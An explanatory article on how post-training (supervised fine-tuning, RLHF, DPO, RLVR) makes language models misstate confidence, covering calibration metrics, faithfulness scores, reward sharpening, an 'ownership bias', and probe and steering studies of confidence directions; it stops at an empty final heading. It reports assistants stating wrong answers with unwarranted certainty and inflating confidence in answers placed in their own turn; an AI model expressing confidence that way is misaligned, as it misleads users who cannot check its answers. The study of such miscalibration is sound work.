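# How post-trained language models misstate their confidence

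## What it means for a model to express confidence well or badly

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and people ask the assistants questions whose answers they often cannot check for themselves. Each answer gives some indication of how far to trust it. The assistant may add "probably" or give a percentage, but mostly the indication comes from the tone, and readers take an answer without any qualification as certain.

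Assistants often express confidence badly. They state false things without qualification and hedge on things they reliably get right. Some express nearly the same confidence in every answer, however hard the question. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is part of the cause.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a base model, which only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). They then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and extends the pattern with the same question about Germany and Italy. An assistant answers that the capital is Paris. Four post-training methods matter most here.

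Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The model trains on example questions with good answers, still by predicting the next token, until it responds in that format.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

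Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but skips the reward model. It adjusts the assistant directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, but the rejected answer's falls further.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A correct answer earns a positive reward and a wrong one earns zero. In the basic version, the reward does not depend on how sure the answer sounded.

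Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of this sequence. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they took a base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR to produce a version that reasons at length before it answers. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. They also released the model as it stood after each stage, so outsiders can test which stage changes its confidence, something they can't do with most commercial assistants.

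Post-training recipes differ a good deal. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT was fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples and then trained with RLHF, whereas by 2026 several laboratories were training specialist models and distilling their skills into one, as Lambert recounts. A finding about "post-training" in general may therefore not apply to every assistant.

### Where confidence shows

A model expresses confidence most directly through the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the answer position, rescale them to sum to one, and take the largest as the model's confidence. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". Both methods require access to token probabilities, which the companies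 behind commercial assistants often withhold.

Researchers can measure stated confidence without access to token probabilities by asking the model for a percentage or a grade. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used seven grades from "very low" to "very high" and mapped them to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The model generates the number or grade as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may not agree with the token probabilities.

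Hedges are the expressions of confidence that ordinary users see most. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define them as words or phrases that express ambiguity, caution or indecisiveness about what a text contains. To compare a hedge with anything else, somebody has to turn it into a number, but readers disagree on the number, so a hedge is better thought of as a range than as a point. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. Across English expressions of every strength, the average interval ran from 0.39 to 0.61. Responses also differed between languages. Japanese readers, for instance, gave lower values to expressions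 of high certainty.

An assistant can also decline to answer, which makes its other responses harder to score. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested the GPT and Gemini models of that time. About 1% of responses to a plain prompt gave no answer, rising to 10% when the prompt asked the models to express uncertainty. They excluded these responses because a refusal contains no claim to score. The scores therefore cover only the questions a model attempted, and a model that declines the hard ones may look better than it is.

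Finally, confidence can be measured by agreement among repeated answers. Assistants normally pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies. Yona and colleagues drew 20 more answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that did not contradict the original. If the first answer gives 1961 as Barack Obama's birth year, then "August 4, 1961" agrees with it and "1962" contradicts it. Five contradictions among the 20 would give a confidence of 0.75. The method works on any assistant, but it multiplies the computation needed, and 20 samples can yield only 21 different values.

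These channels can indicate different levels of confidence for the same model. Terranova and colleagues gave a set of models 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language and compared four of the channels. Token probabilities tracked accuracy best, followed by agreement among repeated answers, hedges, and stated numbers. Multiple-choice questions suit token probabilities best because the whole answer is a single letter. In free text, a model may split its probability between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" even when it isn't uncertain about the state.

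Researchers estimate what they call a model's internal confidence from its token probabilities, its repeated answers to a question, or its hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it computes). The evidence that these methods measure a single quantity is weak. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimators to the same written-out reasoning. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 82% of a set of legal questions right and 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its confidence was higher on the legal questions when measured by token probabilities (0.74 against 0.61) and by agreement among repeated answers (0.81 against 0.70). The estimator that draws on hidden states gave a higher score on the expert questions (0.82, against 0.77 for the legal ones). Differences in scale could explain why the estimators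 give different values, but are unlikely to explain why they rank the two sets differently. How far to trust a claim about internal confidence therefore depends on which estimator the study used.

### Two standards: the facts and the model's own confidence

The older standard is calibration. An assistant is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration measures confidence against the facts, and it applies only to groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

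Faithful calibration asks instead whether the words match the model's internal confidence. Yona and colleagues split a response into separate claims. For each claim they estimate its decisiveness *d*, which is the probability a reader would assign to the claim judging by the response alone, and the model's internal confidence *c*. For a response with *n* claims the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |*d* − *c*|

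*MetaFaith* (2025), a later paper that uses the same measure, gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". The sentence makes two claims, the first flatly and the second with a hedge. Suppose that readers interpret the flat claim as expressing a confidence of 1.0 and the hedged one 0.5, while the model's repeated answers indicate an internal confidence of 1.0 and 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the faithfulness is 0.8. A gap lowers the score in the same way whether the wording expresses too much confidence or too little.

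When a model has learned a falsehood, its answer can be faithful but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues imagine a model whose training text included conspiracy theories. Suppose it has learned that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and gives this answer in all 20 resampled responses. Stating the claim without a hedge is perfectly faithful, because the wording matches the model's internal confidence. It is poorly calibrated if most of the model's equally firm answers on such subjects are false. A heavy hedge ("I think so, but I'm really not sure") would fit the model's accuracy on such questions but would be unfaithful, because it would understate the model's internal confidence.

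Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness over calibration because a calibrated model must be able to tell its true claims from its false ones, and it may not be able to. Where it can't, the only calibrated policy is to hedge everything equally, which helps no one. Faithfulness relies instead on the model's own variability, which is in principle always available to it. This argument seems right but incomplete, because the user who asked about the Great Wall wants to know about the Wall, and a false claim misleads them just as much when it faithfully reflects the model's confidence. Judging faithfulness also depends on the choice of estimator, and Gani and colleagues found that estimators disagree.

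It helps to check both whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence and whether that confidence matches its accuracy, because the two failures need different fixes. If the wording doesn't match the internal confidence, changing how the model talks may fix the problem. If the wording matches but the answers are still less reliable than they sound, the internal confidence is too high, and reporting it faithfully won't help.

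A plain average of faithfulness scores can mislead. If a model is always fully decisive (*d* = 1), its average faithfulness equals its average internal confidence, so a model that is 80% confident on average scores 0.8 without adapting its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers by internal confidence and weight each confidence level equally. With this weighting, constant decisiveness scores 0.5, which serves as the baseline.

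### Measuring confidence against the facts

Three numbers recur in the experiments on calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in it that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total, acc(*b*) is the share right and conf(*b*) is the mean confidence. Zero is best. The Brier score works answer by answer, without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

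Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Low is again good, and the squaring makes a confident error expensive.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with a tie counted as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

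An example shows how the three behave. Two assistants each answer ten questions and get six right. The first states a confidence of 0.9 every time, so all ten answers fall into one bin with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, and its ECE is 0.3. The second states 0.6 every time, which matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. In all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, both have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The table adds two assistants whose confidence does distinguish between right and wrong answers.

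| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on the six right, 0.3 on the four wrong | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.9 on the six right, 0.8 on the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

The assistant in the second row has a better ECE than the one in the third, although the third is plainly more useful. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes predictions like the second assistant's as "uninformative but perfectly calibrated", and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report AUROC alongside ECE for the same reason in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. AUROC, however, doesn't measure whether the stated confidence matches the accuracy. The assistant in the last row ranks its answers perfectly, even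 though everything it claims with 80% confidence is false.

The Brier score penalizes both faults but combines them in one number. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right, the expected score at a stated confidence *p* is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated confidence is exactly right, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. When *q* is 0.6, the first term is 0.24, which is the whole score in the second row. Stating 0.9 adds 0.3², or 0.09, which gives the 0.33 in the first row. An assistant that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones also has a lower first term on average, because *q* is then no longer 0.6 for every answer.

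How calibration is measured affects comparisons between papers. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Stating 0.3 throughout would also give the ten answers an ECE of 0.3, but from underconfidence. Studies also differ in which answers they score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who find that post-training worsens calibration, had the models give a confidence for all four options of each question, three of which are wrong. Many other studies score only the option the model chose, which can give quite different values for the same model. Some confidence signals are not on a probability scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often mis-scaled and agreement among a few samples is coarse, though both can still rank answers well.

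### Three ways to fail

A model is overconfident when its answers are wrong more often than their wording implies. In 2024 tests by Yona and colleagues, one assistant, asked about an obscure film, answered, "The screenwriter for 'The Dress' was Harold Pinter." In fact, the Dutch director Alex van Warmerdam wrote it. When a prompt encouraged hedging, the assistant named van Warmerdam and added "probably". One confident mistake does not prove overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated assistant will be wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

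A model hedges without cause when it qualifies a claim that it reliably gets right, or states low confidence in it. An example is "I could be mistaken, but I believe the capital of France is Paris." If the model answers correctly this time but gives a different answer in half of its repeated attempts, the hedge has a cause.

Collapsed uncertainty is a loss of variation that makes hard and easy questions look alike. For example, the assistant states "Confidence: 95%" both when it names the capital of France and when it names the screenwriter of *The Dress*. The term can refer to stated confidence that bunches on a few values, as Wang and colleagues describe, or to answers, when training concentrates the model's probability on one response and takes it away from alternatives that may also be correct.

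Averaging can hide both underconfidence and overconfidence. Suppose an assistant states a confidence of 0.7 for each of twenty answers. Ten are of a kind it always gets right, so 0.7 is too low for them. The other ten are of a kind it gets right 40% of the time, so 0.7 is too high for them. Fourteen of the twenty answers are right, which matches the stated confidence of 70%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

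## What post-training does to answer probabilities

Large base models give fairly well-calibrated answer probabilities, and post-training tends to push those probabilities towards 0 and 1. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed both effects early, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The largest Anthropic base model they tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Accuracy and calibration both got worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option.

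The researchers also tested a version trained with RLHF, which looked badly calibrated. Setting the model's temperature, *T*, to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three evaluations. Temperature divides the log-probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to one, so a value above 1 flattens the distribution. At *T* = 2.5, an answer with a probability of 0.9 against a single rival drops to about 0.71. The success of this adjustment suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the differences between answers without otherwise distorting them.

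The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where GPT-4's ECE on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. Some models of that period were better calibrated than others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that 93% of the medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right, while only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were.

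### Six models before and after tuning

The early comparisons used models that are now old, and they left open whether the training or the chat format harms calibration. Assistants receive text in this format, which uses markers to show which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of training and format on MMLU by testing six open-weight models in three versions: the base model, the tuned model without the chat format, and the tuned model with it.

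| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without chat | ECE, tuned with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
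| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from the training. Within each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model. The comparison is between finished releases, so it can't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

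The ECE for Gemma 3 4B almost equals the model's error rate of 41.9%. A model that always put nearly all its probability on its chosen answer would get about that ECE if only the chosen answer counted. The paper describes scoring all four options, but the Brier score it reports for this model, 0.416, is too high for that. With probabilities that sum to one and 58% accuracy, the score could not exceed about 0.32. I would therefore trust the direction of these results more than their exact size.

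Asking the models about their confidence directly gave the same ordering. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in each of the four options with P(True), a stated percentage and a stated grade. For P(True), the average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the tuned models in chat format. It rose from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages and from 0.34 to 0.50 for grades.

### The ownership bias

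Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed who appeared to have given an answer by putting the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn of a chat. They then asked the tuned model how confident it was that the answer was correct. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with grades. The researchers call this an ownership bias.

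The gap varies widely between models. With grades, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and under 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 also showed a gap, of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. The gap also appeared on grade-school mathematics problems and questions without listed options, so the multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain it.

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to side with the user, would produce the opposite result. The paper suggests that a tuned model in effect assumes it had a reason to give any answer that appears in its own turn. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no explicit way to tell their own tokens from someone else's. The chat format labels each turn as the user's or the model's, and that label alone seems to raise confidence, since the model had not chosen most of the answers attributed to it in the multiple-choice test. Part of the gap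 may come from wording, however, because for percentages and grades the question referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

Post-trained models are better calibrated when the request for a confidence presents their answer as part of the user's message. This cut the average expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for grades. Only the grades ended up better calibrated than those of the base models.

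These gains should be discounted somewhat. Three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence across the board will tend to improve the ECE. The models' total confidence in the four mutually exclusive options averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and still between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. The paper also reports no clear separation between the confidence given to right and wrong answers, and moving the answer to another turn doesn't obviously create that separation.

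### Why reward training sharpens probabilities

Training on rewards has a mathematical tendency to exaggerate differences between answers. Take a single prompt. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* before this stage of training, π(*y*) the probability afterwards, and *r*(*y*) the reward. A standard objective is to maximise

*J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

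The first term is the average reward. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. A large β keeps the new distribution close to the old one.

To find the best π, define a candidate distribution

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, so that *q* sums to one. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective leaves

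*J* = β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals *q*. So the optimum is *q*, which is the old probability times exp(reward/β), renormalised.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Post-training multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, which raises them from 1.5 to 11.1 and its probability from 0.6 to about 0.92. If the second answer had the higher reward instead, its probability would rise from 0.4 to about 0.83.

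Sharpening can happen even when the reward is accurate. For example, a model might face many questions that it can't tell apart, where its first answer is right 60% of the time and its second 40%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the first answer earns 0.2 more on average. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by the same factor as before and the first answer's probability again reaches 0.92, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. With no KL penalty, the best policy is to give the first answer every time. A reward model that favours confident wording would add a separate pressure. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

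A fixed reward difference adds a constant to the log-odds, whereas temperature divides them, so a single temperature can't undo the shift for every answer. Undoing a move from 0.6 to 0.92 takes a temperature of about 5.9. The same reward difference moves 0.9 to 0.985, and undoing that takes a temperature of only 1.9. Kadavath and colleagues' single temperature worked across three evaluations, so RLHF had probably stretched the log-odds more evenly there. Extreme sharpening is harder to reverse. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Rescaling can't separate these answers because each model gave them all the same confidence.

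### Why predicting text preserves calibration

Base training and supervised fine-tuning instead minimize the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually follows. In the example of the indistinguishable questions, a model that gives the first answer probability *p* has an average loss of −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*). This loss is lowest at the calibrated value, *p* = 0.6.

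In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from tokens to meanings. They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer, however it was phrased. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was 60% accurate, it could lower its loss by making every phrasing of its most common answer slightly less likely. The researchers argue that base training should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict its likely answer before it starts writing.

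In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, even the smallest. Many tuned models were poorly calibrated, and they were typically overconfident. For example, the base version of Mistral 7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

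Post-training doesn't cause all the miscalibration in models that reason. When base models worked through mathematics problems step by step, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the 50 responses. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance.

### Comparing the training methods

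Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration, while DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), harm it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three of these methods on the same data and averaged the results over seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
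|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best, but the other two methods also lowered the ECE slightly, which the authors attribute to higher accuracy. They didn't test PPO, and their starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so they showed that supervised training can improve the calibration of a model that is already sharpened.

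In their results on trivia questions, one group of the GRPO model's answers was right 44% of the time but had an average confidence of 0.01. The next group up was right 67% of the time and had an average confidence of 0.96. The supervised model's average confidence was 0.46 and 0.64 on comparable groups. Sharpening had made the GRPO model underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second.

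Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a similar ranking in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. On commonsense questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-1.7B's ECE from 0.299 to 0.074. GRPO reduced it only to 0.244, though it improved accuracy more. Only the GRPO models reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

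The authors' other experiments suggest that reasoning strongly affects confidence. They measured confidence at the decision token, which carries the final choice. Before any further training, when the models reasoned first, this token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of sampled responses. The authors then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. After the model has reasoned, the probability mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option and is a poor guide to whether that option is right. A KL penalty during GRPO lowered the ECE only from 0.244 to 0.231, which makes sense because the penalty keeps the model close to one that is already overconfident.

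The ranking is less clear when confidence is measured at other points. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities on them. Their confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are.

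Before reasoning began, the distilled model's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.53 and GRPO 0.32, which is worse than chance. During reasoning, the supervised model's confidence was the most useful for abandoning bad attempts early. After reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful for filtering finished solutions. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered accuracy for the other two methods by about five points.

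Part of the explanation is that the early and late signals estimate different things. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model is likely to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards concerns whether this particular answer is correct. Li and colleagues tested how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not whether its values match accuracy. Their evidence comes only from mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model.

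### Stated numbers as an alternative

If post-training distorts token probabilities, asking the assistant to state its confidence as a number might work better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that it usually did for the versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude available at the time. On three question-answering benchmarks, stated confidence often had about half the ECE of the models' token probabilities.

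The newer results don't support this as a general rule. In the 2026 tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuned models' stated percentages had about twice the average ECE of P(True), 0.61 against 0.29. Differences between the tasks could explain some of the conflict. Tian and colleagues asked models about answers they had produced themselves, whereas the 2026 tests attributed every option to the model, including three wrong ones per question. A model that readily endorses whatever appears in its own turn would do much worse on the 2026 tests.

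## How an internal signal becomes a stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy either because the model contains no better information about its chances of being right, or because it contains that information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. To find out which, researchers examine the hidden states from which the model computes its output.

### Reading and changing hidden states

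A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (usually thousands of them) that researchers treat as a vector *h*. A linear probe reads a quantity from this vector with a weighted sum:

estimate = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* using hidden states from questions where they know the outcome, such as whether the model answered correctly. If the probe also predicts the outcome on new questions, the hidden states contain information about the outcome, though the model may not use that information.

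Steering tests whether a direction in the model's hidden states affects its output. Researchers compute a direction *v* by taking the average hidden state when the model states high confidence and subtracting the average when it states low confidence. They then add α*v* to the hidden state while the model writes. If stated confidence rises when α is positive and falls when α is negative, the direction has a causal effect on the confidence the model reports.

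The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). If they are orthogonal, moving a hidden state along one doesn't change its position along the other.

### More information inside than in the number

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open-weight families, on four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. Each model answered every question 50 times, and its accuracy on a question was the share of those answers that were correct. Miao and Ungar used a probe to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which didn't mention confidence, before the model had begun to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the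 variation in accuracy on new questions.

Other studies have compared probes directly with stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher in AUROC than stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning, with nearly half the calibration error. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that probes also did better in two reasoning models, including on question sets that the probe had not been fitted to, and describes training the models to state better confidence numbers.

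A model can state high confidence in wrong answers even when an internal signal distinguishes them from right ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, under 19 image conditions, most of them degraded. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even in low light, where only 22% of its answers were right. An internal measure of confidence from the same predictions detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99.

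### From the answer to the number

A model could compute its confidence only when asked for it, or compute it while processing the answer and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, in that order. A token's hidden state cannot depend on later text, so any information about confidence at the line break must have arisen before the request.

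Steering at the line break raised and lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating also changed it, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. Copying the line break's hidden state from a low-confidence example into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged.

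They also blocked the colon's access to particular tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than in a control condition, while blocking the line break changed it up to 21% of the time. Confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating, though the effects are modest enough that there may be other routes. Most of the results also held in a smaller Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

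The stored signal contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a cruder signal. In a task where the computation ran on corrupted input, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. Either kind of signal would produce high confidence in a wrong answer that looks right.

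Gemma's ratings still helped separate right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71. The average log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, so the richer signal didn't make the rating a better guide to correctness than log-probability.

### Separate directions for being right and sounding sure

Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe to predict the confidence a model would state. Both accuracy and stated confidence could be read linearly, but the two probes pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, so the two probes were about as unrelated as a random pair.

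Comparing only one direction per signal could miss structure that the signals share, so the researchers also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The signals are therefore largely separate, with a small overlap in some layers.

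Steering confirmed that the confidence direction controls the confidence a model states. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B stated an average confidence of 65% without steering, 23% when steered down and 99% when steered up. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B on some datasets. Directions taken from base models also worked in the tuned versions, where steering down lowered Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence from 88% to 11%. Post-training had evidently left this direction in place, even though the tuned model's usual confidence was high.

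The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question. On mathematics, this reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 and Qwen's from 0.360 to 0.107. The correction used only information from each model's own hidden states, which suggests that much of the error arose when the models reported their confidence.

**Solving and rating together.** The relation between the accuracy and confidence signals changed when one prompt asked the model to both solve the problem and rate its confidence. Miao and Ungar tested this by comparing differences in average hidden states instead of probe weights. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for accuracy and confidence had a cosine of up to +0.26. When it did both, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so hidden states associated with high confidence tended to be associated with low accuracy.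 Steering confidence under the joint prompt also reduced the model's accuracy.

They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats the effort a hard problem requires as a sign of engagement, which inflates its confidence. The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. The joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the hidden states were taken from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks changed the relation. Asking for the confidence in a separate pass avoids the problem whatever its cause.

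In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise stated confidence in two tuned models with 3 billion parameters each. They took wrong answers that a model had given high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They focused on the cases where this lowered the model's confidence and traced which components accounted for the difference.

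The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten recurred across datasets. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Tests with substituted answers indicated that the circuit responds to the presence of an answer, largely regardless of whether it is right.

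Steering these components reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.020, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that got a fifth of its answers right and always stated 20% confidence would score nearly the same (an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16). Zhao and colleagues evaluated the change with ECE, Brier scores and calibration curves, not AUROC. They show that the circuit raises confidence, but the intervention may have lowered every rating without making the ratings more informative.

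### Words, refusals and numbers

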